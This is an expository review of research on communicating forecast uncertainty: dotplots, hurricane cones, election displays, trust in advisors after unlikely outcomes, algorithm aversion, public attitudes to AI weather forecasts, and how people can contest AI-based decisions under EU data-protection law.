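The best evidence for dotplots comes from studies of bus arrival predictions. Kay, Kola and colleagues designed dotplots for a phone app that predicts arrival times and tested them in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016). People's estimates of the chance that a bus would arrive by a given time varied slightly less with dotplots than with a smooth probability curve. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) then tested decisions by paying people according to how well they timed their trips to the bus stop. People who saw 50 dots reached 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw no information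 about uncertainty. Dotplots also led to better decisions than written statements of the chance.

Passengers, like the students in the salting game, repeatedly practiced a simple, familiar choice. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence for using dotplots in everyday decisions than in rare emergencies.

### The hurricane cone

The hurricane cone is one of the most familiar pictures of uncertainty in the United States. When a storm approaches, the National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a cone that widens along the storm's expected path, showing where its centre may go. Forecasters have traditionally set the cone's width so that about two-thirds of their past errors would fall inside it.

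Many people read the edge of a hurricane forecast cone as the boundary of the danger. A family that lives just outside it may think it is safe, but the centre of the storm leaves the cone fairly often, and even when it stays inside, wind, rain and flooding can reach far beyond it. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) studied this misreading in Florida after the 2004 hurricane season. They also described people who focused on the line down the middle of the cone and treated it as the path the storm would take.

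A storm's forecast cone widens because forecasts become less certain further ahead, but a reader could easily think that the storm itself is growing. A picture can replace one confusion about the event with another. Residents outside the cone need a forecast of how likely damaging winds are at their own homes, and adding a number such as "two-thirds" to the cone wouldn't give them that.

Forecasters could draw many possible storm tracks instead of a cone. Craig and colleagues say that, in weather forecasts generally, pictures that emphasise alternative outcomes make people more aware of the risk but can distract them from the most likely outcome.

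### Ten simulated elections

Most studies of format show people a forecast once, but residents see forecasts from the same source repeatedly. *In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) tested election forecasts over a longer series. The same Northwestern University group had tested displays during the 2022 midterms.

In three experiments, 498 people from American swing states each followed ten simulated presidential elections between two invented candidates, Davis and Roberts. Before each election they saw a forecast on a realistic website. Afterwards they learned who had won, rated their trust in the forecast and chose which website to use next time. The websites differed only in how they displayed the forecast. The text version used counts, such as "Davis wins 85 in 100 outcomes", and gave a range of electoral votes. The others used a dotplot with 100 dots, shaded bars showing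 ranges of electoral votes, or an animation of falling balls.

By the end of the first experiment, people had a 44% chance of choosing text, 37% of choosing the dotplot and 18% of choosing the bars. In the second, they preferred the dotplot to the animation by 66% to 34%. In the final experiment, which compared text with the dotplot, they preferred text by 56% to 44%. Trust ratings differed much less than these choices did. Yang and colleagues recommend putting the text first and offering a dotplot to readers who are comfortable with pictures.

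The experiments measured trust and choice, not whether people read the forecasts correctly. When participants gave reasons for choosing a website, 22% mentioned its accuracy, although the researchers had kept the quality of the forecasts similar and shown everyone exactly two wrong ones. A website could therefore seem accurate by luck. People were also more likely to stay with a display after it had predicted the winner correctly.

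The researchers did collect some evidence about interpretation while preparing the study. They wanted to correct for a tendency to treat a likely outcome as nearly certain, so they measured that tendency in a separate task with about 50 people for each display. In their model, the chance that people act on is

chance acted on = Φ(β × Φ⁻¹(stated chance))

where Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier for polls, Φ⁻¹ reverses it, and β measures how much people exaggerate. If β is 1, they take the forecast at face value. The estimates of β were 1.55 for the bars, 2.02 for the dotplot and 2.14 for text. Applied to a 71% chance, which is what FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton, they imply the following.

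| Display | Chance of being chosen at the end of the first experiment | People act as if 71% were |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 44% | 88% |
| Dotplot | 37% | 87% |
| Shaded bars | 18% | 80% |

People exaggerated most when reading the displays that were chosen most often. A council that picks a format by asking residents which they like could end up with one that encourages overconfidence. However, the samples were small, and the bars gave no win probability, so their readers had to infer one from the ranges.

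These results also differ from those of Westwood and colleagues, whose participants read "87%" and put the candidate's chance at only about 70%. The difference may come from the tasks, since people may choose a cautious number when they have to state a probability but behave as if the favourite can't lose when they have to back a winner. Researchers therefore need to measure both how people interpret a forecast and how they act on it.

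### How much numeracy matters

Numeracy, the ability to work with numbers, makes less difference than whether a forecast uses a word or a number. Mandel and Irwin gave participants a ten-question numeracy test and found correlations of 0.18 to 0.24 between their scores and how closely they matched NATO's definitions, so numeracy accounted for about 3% to 6% of the variation. Using a number instead of a word raised the share of correct estimates from 40% to 69%.

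People who answered "50%" were no less numerate than the others. Some of them seem to have had no number in mind for "likely". In the group that saw only words, 11% gave about 50% as their best, lowest and highest estimates, compared with 0.3% of people who saw numbers.

Kause and colleagues' review of 89 studies also found that people with better numerical skills understood climate uncertainty better. But only 7 of the studies used nationally representative samples, and people with very weak numerical skills may be rare among students and online volunteers. Training doesn't guarantee a correct reading. One review covered by Craig and colleagues found that doctors and medical students often overestimated probabilities from certain diagnostic tests.

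The evidence gives little support for leaving out numbers, since a less numerate reader who sees only "unlikely" still has to guess how large the chance is. Many organisations leave them out because they believe the public can't process them. Craig and colleagues suggest that words and numbers may work best together. Mandel and Irwin found no benefit from adding the word, but both positions support giving the number.

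### One forecast written four ways

Suppose an AI advisor puts the chance of a flood on Thursday at 20%, and a council wants to publish the forecast. The table compares four ways of writing it.

| Version | Misreadings it leaves open | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Flooding is unlikely on Thursday." | How large the chance is, and whether a flood could happen at all | Mandel and Irwin on words and numbers |
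| "There is a 20% chance of flooding on Thursday." | Which places would flood, and what the 20% is a percentage of | Gigerenzer and colleagues on rain forecasts |
| "There is a 20% chance that the river will come over the wall at Mill Street on Thursday. It does so on 20% of days when the upstream gauge reads what it does now." | How deep the water would be, and what "days when the gauge reads what it does now" means | Juanchich and Sirota on wording |
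| "The river comes over the wall at Mill Street on 20 out of 100 days when the upstream gauge reads what it does today. On the other 80, it does not." A grid of 100 days shows 20 in blue. | How deep the water would be, and whether the squares stand for days, streets or people | Craig and colleagues on icon arrays, and Joslyn on giving the chance of no rain |

The first version is the worst because it omits the number. The second is better, but residents could still take it to mean that a fifth of the town will flood. The third names the wall, so residents are much less likely to read it that way.

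The fourth version is probably the best for a public notice, but its advantage over the third is uncertain. It reminds people that the river may stay below the wall, and its grid shows both possibilities. A similar reminder helped Joslyn's students with rain forecasts. But the salting game gives little reason to expect better decisions from counts than from percentages, and nobody in these studies compared the two complete versions for a flood. The third version may be more practical on a small screen.

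None of the four tells residents whether to act, which also depends on the cost of acting and the loss that acting could prevent.

### An experiment with AI forecasts

To settle the choice, researchers could randomly assign people without training in probability to one of the four versions. They should use real AI forecasts of public events whose outcomes are still unknown, such as floods and elections, not quiz questions. Half of the participants would be told that the forecast came from an AI, and half would see the same forecast without a source. Comparing the two groups would show whether the best format changes when people know an AI is involved.

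Participants would first explain what the forecast meant, and the researchers would decide in advance which answers to count as correct. Participants would then make a choice with money at stake, knowing what it costs to act and what they could lose. Last, they would rate how much they liked the format. Some forecasts should fall just above the threshold for acting and some just below it, because an error of a few percentage points matters most there.

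If people read the third version correctly 60% of the time and the fourth 70%, an experiment would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing four versions, each with and without the AI label, would require about 2,800 people. Councils should include the picture if the fourth version improved both readings and decisions, but the third version would be enough if the fourth improved only the ratings. A further group could receive the third version from a chatbot and ask it questions, which would show whether conversation corrects the remaining misreadings or only makes people more confident in them.

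## Whether stating uncertainty costs trust, before and after a miss

A council that publishes "a 20% chance of flooding" may worry that residents will think less of an advisor that can't tell them what will happen, or that if the river does flood, they will complain that the council put the chance at only 20%. Either worry gives officials a reason to leave out the number, even though people read numbers more accurately than words. Experiments suggest that stating uncertainty does little harm to trust before the outcome. The risk to trust is greater afterwards, because people judge forecasters by single results and may forgive an AI less readily than a person.

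### Ranges and vague caveats

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest test of the first worry. It reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only the number, a second also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third also read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

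| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to either kind of trust, while the caveat lowered trust in the number by a full point. People who read the caveat also thought the number was much more uncertain than people who saw the range did. This is likely because the range shows that the unemployment figure is probably within about 5% of the truth, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" lets readers imagine an error of any size.

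When the researchers pooled their first four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the caveat by 0.55. Trust in the source fell less, and less consistently. The caveat reduced trust in the writers in the first experiment, but this effect did not replicate in the next three.

Doubling the width of the range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers seem to notice that there is a range but pay little attention to its width, as in the election experiment where people ignored the margin of error. So a forecaster loses little by giving a wide range, though readers may not learn much from it.

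For the fifth experiment, van der Bles and colleagues changed a live BBC News article in October 2019. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, some saw "an estimated 3.9%", and some saw the estimate with a range, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but did not reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. However, the 1,531 people who answered the survey already trusted the statisticians, and less trusting readers may have skipped it.

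These numbers described the present or the past, and people might react differently to a forecast. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this in May 2020 with 2,309 people in Britain. Some read that COVID-19 had killed about 555 people a day in the past week, and others that it would kill about 591 a day in the coming week. The forecast had a much wider range, from 371 to 1,081. People trusted the forecast as much as the current figure, and the range did not significantly reduce their trust in either. The vague caveat again lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

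A larger study by the same team, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, did find that adding a range to a hospitalisation rate lowered trust in the number. The drop was 0.15 points out of 7, too small for most studies to detect. Trust in the source did not change significantly, but Kerr and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which people who saw future COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less.

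Averages can also hide opposite reactions. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, studies of environmental health risks found that between 25% and 49% of people saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A council that publishes a range can expect a few complaints even if most residents don't mind.

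Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable. A person who assumed that the government counts the unemployed exactly should trust the figure less after learning that it is an estimate. The results are reassuring mainly because people who lose trust in the number do not usually lose trust in those who produced it.

### Unsure advisors and uncertain advice

A range describes the possible values of a quantity, such as the height of a river, while a probability forecast, such as the chance of a flood, is purely a statement of uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested probability forecasts in 11 studies with 4,806 people. They distinguished advisors who seem unsure from advice that is uncertain.

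In some of the studies, participants predicted the results of sports games on the day of play, with advice based on betting markets. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes one advisor who said flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win, one who gave them "a 57 percent chance", and one who began with "I am not sure, but I think". Participants thought less of advisors who said they were not sure. But they rated advisors who gave a probability or a range at least as highly as those who made a flat prediction, and when choosing between two advisors, most chose the one whose advice was uncertain. The one exception was the word "probably", which lowered ratings of otherwise confident advisors.

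A chatbot can express the same doubt in words or as a percentage. In the quiz experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, "I am not sure" helped readers when it matched the model's own probability. The results from Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a chatbot could give the same information as a percentage without seeming less competent.

People may like an advisor and still ignore the advice, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, measured what people did. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants made their own predictions, saw an advisor's best guess and could earn money for accuracy. Half or more of the participants in each study also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that a football game would produce between 30 and 60 points.

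Showing the range made people slightly more likely to follow the advice. In the largest sports study, with 3,842 people, participants chose the model's prediction over their own 33.1% of the time with the range and 30.4% without it. The effect was in the same direction in 11 of the 12 studies and was statistically significant in seven.

One of the studies used real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and measured how far people moved towards the advice:

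weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 140,000 deaths, reads a forecast of 150,000 and revises the estimate to 145,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.52 when the forecast included a range and 0.48 when it didn't.

These effects are small, but they contradict the belief that admitting uncertainty makes people ignore a forecast. A larger problem is that most participants in the sports studies preferred their own predictions whether or not they saw a range, even though the model was more accurate than they were in every study designed to give them good advice.

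### How little one result shows

After the event, people can compare the forecast with what happened, but a single result, such as a dry Thursday after a 20% flood forecast, is usually weak evidence of how good the forecast was.

Before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, forecasts of the Democrats' chance of winning the House of Representatives ranged from 84% to 98%. The Democrats won. This result favours the 98% forecast over the 84% forecast by a factor of only 1.17 (0.98/0.84). A voter who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now give the 98% forecast a 54% chance of being the right one.

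A Republican win would have been much more informative. One forecast gave it a 16% chance and the other 2%, so it would have favoured the first by a factor of 8. A single result can strongly favour one forecaster over another only if the other was nearly certain it wouldn't happen. In 2016, for example, Donald Trump's victory favoured a forecaster who had given him a 29% chance over one who had given him 1% by a factor of 29. A voter who had thought the two equally likely to be right should have become about 97% sure of the first.

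To check less extreme forecasts, people need a long record. Suppose an AI advisor gives many unrelated events a 70% chance, and a critic suspects that events of this kind really happen 80% of the time. If the advisor is right, about 105 of 150 such events should happen. If the critic is right, the number should be about 120. Chance alone makes the first total vary with a standard deviation of

√(150 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 5.6

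A result of 117 or more would be about two standard deviations above 105, so it would be unlikely if the advisor were right. If the critic were right, it would happen nearly 80% of the time. About 150 forecasts therefore give the critic a good chance of detecting the error. With only ten forecasts, the expected totals would be 7 if the advisor were right and 8 if the critic were, too close to tell who was right.

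Americans elect a new House every two years, so 150 forecasts of who will control it would take 300 years. Forecasts for individual districts provide more data, but if the polls share errors, as they did across states in 2016, those forecasts can provide far less evidence than the same number of forecasts of unrelated events. A flood advisor could make 150 forecasts within a few years if it covers many rivers, although one storm can also flood several rivers at once.

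### Grading the 2026 midterms

Many commentators treated the midterms as a test that forecasters would pass or fail. In *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory*, Croucher (2026) called them a stress test of the credibility of polls and prediction markets. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two markets in the article, had recently had an embarrassing miss in Brazil's presidential runoff on 25 October. That morning, both gave Flávio Bolsonaro roughly an 80% chance of winning, and he lost. Croucher suggested that if a second 80% favourite lost within days, it would look more like a recurring error than bad luck.

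Two particular 80% favourites in unrelated races would both lose only 4% of the time. But the markets price many races, and people notice the upsets afterwards. In ten unrelated races, each with an 80% favourite, at least two favourites would lose about 62% of the time, even if every price were calibrated. To judge the markets fairly, critics would have to count all the 80% favourites, including those who won.

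Democrats also won the Senate, where forecasters had disagreed much more. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final probabilities.

| Forecaster or market | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
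| The Economist | about 93% | about 50% |

The Senate result favours Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's current site, over The Economist by a factor of about 1.6, which is stronger evidence than the House result but still weak. Morris ranks FiftyPlusOne second overall, behind Silver Bulletin, on six measures of accuracy that also cover individual races.

Morris is grading his own model, and some of his comparisons make the evidence look stronger than it is. For the House, FiftyPlusOne had a Brier score of 0.0003, against 0.026 for Decision Desk HQ, which had published the 84% forecast. One score is more than 80 times the other, but FiftyPlusOne gave the actual result only 1.17 times the probability that Decision Desk HQ did. Morris also reports that his Senate forecast beat both markets on all 95 days from 1 August. The same election decided all 95 comparisons, so they were not separate tests.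 FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats a higher chance than the markets did every day, so it would have lost on all 95 days if the Democrats had fallen short.

A less accurate forecaster can rank first after one election. Suppose the Democrats' true chance of winning the House was 90%. The 84% forecast would then have been off by 6 points and the 98% forecast by 8, yet the 98% forecast would have had the better score nine times out of ten. Nobody knows the true chance, so the result can't show whether this happened. Morris acknowledges that very small differences between models could have changed the order.

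He also writes that perfectly calibrated forecasts would have earned a Brier score of 0. That is true only if every forecast is 0% or 100%. A forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21 on them. An experienced forecaster made this mistake in a public explanation, so we can hardly expect untrained readers to avoid it.

A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), reached a different verdict on the markets. It found that they did no better than election forecasts for most of the campaign, but did better near election day, as forecasts and polls became out of date. Rankings can depend on which races and dates the grader includes. A council choosing an AI advisor would have the same difficulty with a ranking published by the advisor's developer.

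A forecast also affects how people judge the politicians. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, observed on election day that people often judge results against the expectations set by forecasts. When polls are wrong, some people blame the polls and others decide that a party underperformed. Fisher wrote that winning the House would be an achievement for the Democrats "but not a remarkable one", because everyone expected it. He noted that forecasts pointed to about as many seats as the party won in 2006 (233) and 2018 (235), or perhaps more. The party won at least 255. Scores based only on who won control miss an error of this size, even though the error is better evidence about a model than who won.

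### When an "unlikely" event happens

Unlike voters, who can see several competing election forecasts, residents who have read one flood warning have nothing to compare it with. If a flood follows a forecast that gave it a low probability, they may conclude that the forecaster was wrong. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested whether the wording of the forecast affects how much credibility the forecaster loses.

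In their first experiment, 291 people read that a volcano was erupting. A volcanologist told some of them that the lava was "unlikely" to reach 3.5 km, and others that there was a "20% likelihood" of this. Two more groups saw both the word and the number, in opposite orders. Participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the expert was, learned that the lava had gone beyond 3.5 km, and rated the expert again.

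The volcanologist lost credibility in every group, most with "unlikely" and least with "20% likelihood". People also rated the "unlikely" prediction as less correct, although both versions had allowed for what happened. Giving both with the word first, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)", was significantly worse than giving the number alone.

A second experiment, with 243 people, found the same difference between words and numbers for floods and forest fires. A range of 10–30% protected trust in the expert as much as a single figure did. In a third experiment, with 246 people, the width of the range (10–30% or 15–25%) made no significant difference.

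Some loss of trust after a miss is reasonable. Suppose a resident is 90% sure that an expert is reliable, meaning that events the expert gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. The alternative is that the expert knows nothing and such events happen half the time. When one happens, it is 2.5 times as likely under the second possibility (0.5/0.2), so the resident should become about 78% sure that the expert is reliable. If the expert had instead said "unlikely" and the resident took that to mean 5%, the factor would be 10 and the resident should be only 47% sure. The word may therefore reduce trust more than the number would, because people read it as a stronger claim than the expert intended.

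The wording did not significantly affect what people said they would do next. After the surprise, participants were willing to pay more for home insurance, but the increase was similar whichever wording they had seen. Numbers may protect an expert's reputation without making people more likely to act on the next warning.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, repeated the comparison with a new story and added the case Jenkins and colleagues had left out, in which the unlikely event does not happen. In their first experiment, 258 people imagined asking a financial advisor about a stock. The advisor told some participants that a large rise was "unlikely" or had "about a 20% chance", and told others that it was "likely" or had "about a 70% chance". Participants then learned that acting on the forecast had made them richer or poorer.

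The original finding held up. When the stock rose after a low forecast, advisors who had used the number kept more credibility than those who had used the word. But when the stock did not rise, advisors who had used the word earned more credibility. The wording made no difference for high forecasts. Collins and Mandel explain this by the direction of the phrase. "Unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so the advisor gets more blame if the stock rises and more credit if it falls, while "a 20% chance" commits the advisor less clearly to either side.

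This gives advisors a bad incentive. An event with a 20% chance does not happen four times out of five, so an advisor who writes "unlikely" would usually look better than one who gives the number. In the first experiment, the gain from using the word when the event did not happen (0.80 standard deviations) was nearly as large as the loss when it did (0.96). An AI developer that adjusted its system to please users after each forecast could produce one that avoids numbers, even though people understand numbers better. The experiment did not test whether one unexpected flood harms an advisor's reputation more than four dry days can repair, which would change this calculation.

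Participants' judgments depended far more on the result than on the wording. In the first experiment, after only one prediction, they rated credibility at an average of about 7 out of 10 when the forecast fell on the right side of 50% and about 4 when it didn't.

### Reassurance in L'Aquila

The L'Aquila earthquake shows what can happen when officials reassure people that a low risk is no risk. Months of small tremors had frightened residents of this city in central Italy, and scientists met there on 31 March 2009 to assess the risk. That day, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that there was no danger. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives of some victims said the reassurance had persuaded their families to stay indoors.

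In 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in 2015. The only conviction left was that of the official who had told people they were safe, although news reports often described the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. Even a very small chance of a large earthquake that week could have been a good reason not to say "no danger".

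### Mistakes by algorithms

The experts in these stories were human, and people may be less forgiving when an AI makes the mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to the future predictions of an algorithm or of a less accurate person. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

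Giving up on the algorithm cost these participants money, because the human forecaster made larger errors. A mayor who stops using an AI flood model after one missed flood may make the same mistake if the alternative is a worse model or a guess. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. That may help an official who can adjust a forecast before publishing it, but not the residents who receive it.

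The effect of seeing an advisor's past performance has not replicated consistently. In three of their baseball studies, Gaertig and Simmons showed some participants the advisor's recent predictions beside the actual results.

| Study | Advisor | Quality of the advice | Effect of seeing past results on following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 1,076 people | Statistical model | Good | 9 points more often |
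| Fifth, 1,222 people | Statistical model | Good | 5 points less often |
| Sixth, 1,233 people | Human | Random | 4 points less often |

The fifth study is evidence of algorithm aversion, since people who saw how a good model had performed followed it less. The fourth found the opposite. Its participants had no other information about how many hits a baseball game usually produces, so the past results may have shown them that their own guesses were unrealistic. The sixth is inconclusive, because people who noticed that the advice was random were right to ignore it. Together, the studies suggest that seeing a good algorithm make mistakes can make people less willing to follow it, but doesn't always.

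Distrust can also spread from one system to another. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellen Kyung found that people generalise a government AI's failure to other AI systems more than they generalise an official's failure to other officials. They attribute this to a belief that AI systems are much alike. If a welfare agency's algorithm wrongly cuts people's benefits, residents may then trust a council's flood model less, although the two systems share only the label "AI".

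The inference is sometimes sound. If two councils' chatbots run on the same language model, they may well make the same mistakes, so a failure in one town is evidence about the other town's chatbot. But few residents will know which model each council uses, which they would need to know to tell whether the inference holds.

A miss sometimes reduces trust in real forecasts less than these experiments suggest. When Yang and colleagues published forecasts of the 2022 elections for governor, the one wrong call, in Nevada, reduced visitors' trust in the forecast's competence only slightly. But that forecast came from a university team, and the wrong call did no physical damage, as a missed flood forecast can.

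### Distrust before any mistake

Many people already doubt AI weather forecasts they have never seen. The Met Office survey of more than 6,000 British adults asked about conventional forecasts, which use models of atmospheric physics, and about forecasts that AI might produce in future. About 80% said they would be confident making weather-related decisions with physics-based forecasts, and about 40% with AI forecasts. Around 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, compared with 45% for AI.

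Part of the gap in perceived accuracy reflects a lack of knowledge, not distrust. According to the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, about a fifth of respondents didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, while fewer than 1% gave that answer about physics-based ones. Among those who gave an opinion, about 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate, which reduces the gap from 33 points to about 22.

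Edward Pope, who led the research, calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism", because people have decades of experience with one kind of forecast and none with the other. That description fits the people who answered "don't know". The Met Office plans to repeat the survey to see whether opinions change.

The Met Office also has evidence that people act on warnings from a source they know. Surveys after its red warning for extreme heat in June found that 96% of people in the area had heard of the warning and that 97% of those took some action. The figures are self-reported, and staying in the shade is much easier than leaving home, but few organisations could hope for a better response. If the Met Office adds AI to its forecasts, residents may trust the new forecasts because they already trust the Met Office, or they may begin to doubt the Met Office itself.

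### Would a published record help?

Evidence is mixed on whether publishing an advisor's whole record might keep people from judging it by one memorable miss. In the experiment with photographs of faces, Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, and this made almost no difference to how they used its advice. In the baseball studies, lists of past results raised reliance on a good model in one case and lowered it in another.

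In the seventh study by Gaertig and Simmons, 1,205 people saw an advisor's record for 15 games. Some were given good advice and others random advice. People followed the good advice about 8 percentage points more often than the random advice. Some may have learned from the record how good the advice was, but the random advice also contained implausible numbers, so others could have rejected it without looking at the record.

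None of these records was designed to explain a miss. A list of games shows each error separately but doesn't show how many to expect, and an overall accuracy of 76% doesn't help with a forecast of 20%. A calibration record would answer the complaint directly. If a flood came after a 20% forecast, the council could point to a notice it had published beforehand: "On 150 earlier days when the system gave this forecast, the river flooded on 31." Residents could see from this that a flood after such a forecast was not unusual.

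Researchers could test whether this works by giving each participant either no record of the advisor's forecasts, a list of 15 recent forecasts and results, or a count like the one in the notice. Half of the participants would have a well-calibrated advisor. The other half would have one that badly understated the danger, with floods following 60 of its 150 forecasts of 20%. Everyone would then see a 20% forecast followed by a flood, and would decide with money at stake whether to rely on the advisor's next forecast.

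With a useful record, people would keep relying on the accurate advisor and rely less on the inaccurate one. If they still relied heavily on both, the record would only have reassured them, and a council could use it to defend a bad system. To test whether the record also reduces algorithm aversion, researchers could tell half of each group that the advisor was an AI and the other half that it was a person.

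The experiment would have to be large, because the effects in earlier studies were small. Detecting a change in reliance from 40% to 45% would take about 1,500 people in each group if each person made one decision. Gaertig and Simmons detected a change of that size with about 600 per group because each person made 15 decisions. But a series of 15 floods would not test how people react to a single flood.

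## What people need to contest a decision based on an AI forecast

Contesting a decision means challenging it, or the forecast behind it, before someone who can change it. A parent who objects to closing the schools needs more than "a 20% chance of flooding" to do this. The parent may believe that the river gauge was broken, that the AI advisor exaggerates, that it compared Thursday with the wrong days, or that 20% is too small a chance to close a school for. These complaints need different information, and different people can answer them. What the council publishes largely determines how easily the parent can contest the decision.

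### Four kinds of objection

| What the parent disputes | Example | Information the parent needs |
|---|---|---|
| The data | The upstream gauge was broken | Which readings the forecast used, and how it would change without them |
| The probability | The system exaggerates | How often floods followed the same forecast in the past |
| The reference class | The system counts days from before the council dredged the river | Which past days it used |
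| The threshold or the values behind it | 20% is too low | What the council thinks closing costs and prevents, who bears the cost, and who set the threshold |

Disputes over errors in the data are the easiest to settle. Suppose again that the river floods on 20 of every 100 days with the current gauge reading, but on only 5 of every 100 autumn days after a wet week, and that the council closes schools when the chance of a flood is above 12.5%. If the gauge is broken, the council knows only that it is autumn and the week was wet, so the chance drops to 5% and the schools should stay open. Anyone can check the gauge, but a parent has no reason to unless the council has said that the forecast depends on it.

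To contest the probability itself, people need a record of how often the event followed earlier forecasts with the same probability. Suppose the river flooded on 31 of 150 earlier days with a 20% forecast, and a parent claims that the real chance on such days is no higher than 12.5%. A 12.5% chance would produce about 19 floods in 150 unrelated days, with a standard deviation of 4, so 31 is about three standard deviations above that, and the parent should probably drop the claim. If the record were only 2 floods in 10 days, the claim would be reasonable, because a 12.5% chance would produce at least 2 floods 36% of the time.

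A parent might accept the record but object to the reference class. Suppose the council dredged the river two years ago, and only 3 of the 31 floods came on the 40 recorded days since then. That rate is 7.5%, which is below the threshold. If the chance of a flood were still 20%, three or fewer floods in 40 days would happen only about 3% of the time. Dredging is also a reason to expect fewer floods regardless of what the record shows, so the parent has a good case for leaving out the older days. The case would be much weaker if the parent had searched the record for a convenient subset. Someone who tried 20 unrelated ways of selecting 40 days would have about a 44% chance of finding at least one with three or fewer floods by luck.

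The threshold depends on how the council weighs a lost school day against a flood, so river data cannot settle an objection to it. A parent who is paid by the hour may reasonably weigh the two harms differently.

If the council got its forecast from a general chatbot, people will find it harder to object to the data, the probability or the reference class, because the same question may get a different answer the next day. People could examine the forecast later only if the council kept the question, the model's name, the date and the full reply.

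### When a score counts as a decision

European law gives people strong rights to contest a prediction, but only if it is about them. The main rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), generally prohibits decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has agreed to. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and challenge the decision.

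The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), extended this rule to probabilities on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a company that estimates how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and told it to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

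The woman was therefore stuck, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU also noted that scoring assumes a person will behave like others with comparable characteristics, so the woman could object to the group SCHUFA had put her in as well as to the data it held.

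The ruling is less helpful for objecting to the threshold for refusing a loan, because the lender usually sets it. Suppose a lender makes €50 when a customer repays a loan and loses €600 when a customer defaults. Lending breaks even when the chance of default is 50/650, or about 7.7%, so the lender refuses a customer whose chance is 8%. The customer could learn from the credit agency exactly how it arrived at 8% and still not know the highest chance of default the lender would have accepted.

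### What an explanation must contain

A second case, from 2025, was about the explanation a company must give. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, which makes the refusal hard to understand. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The court that had to enforce that judgment asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

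According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few customers could understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she can see.

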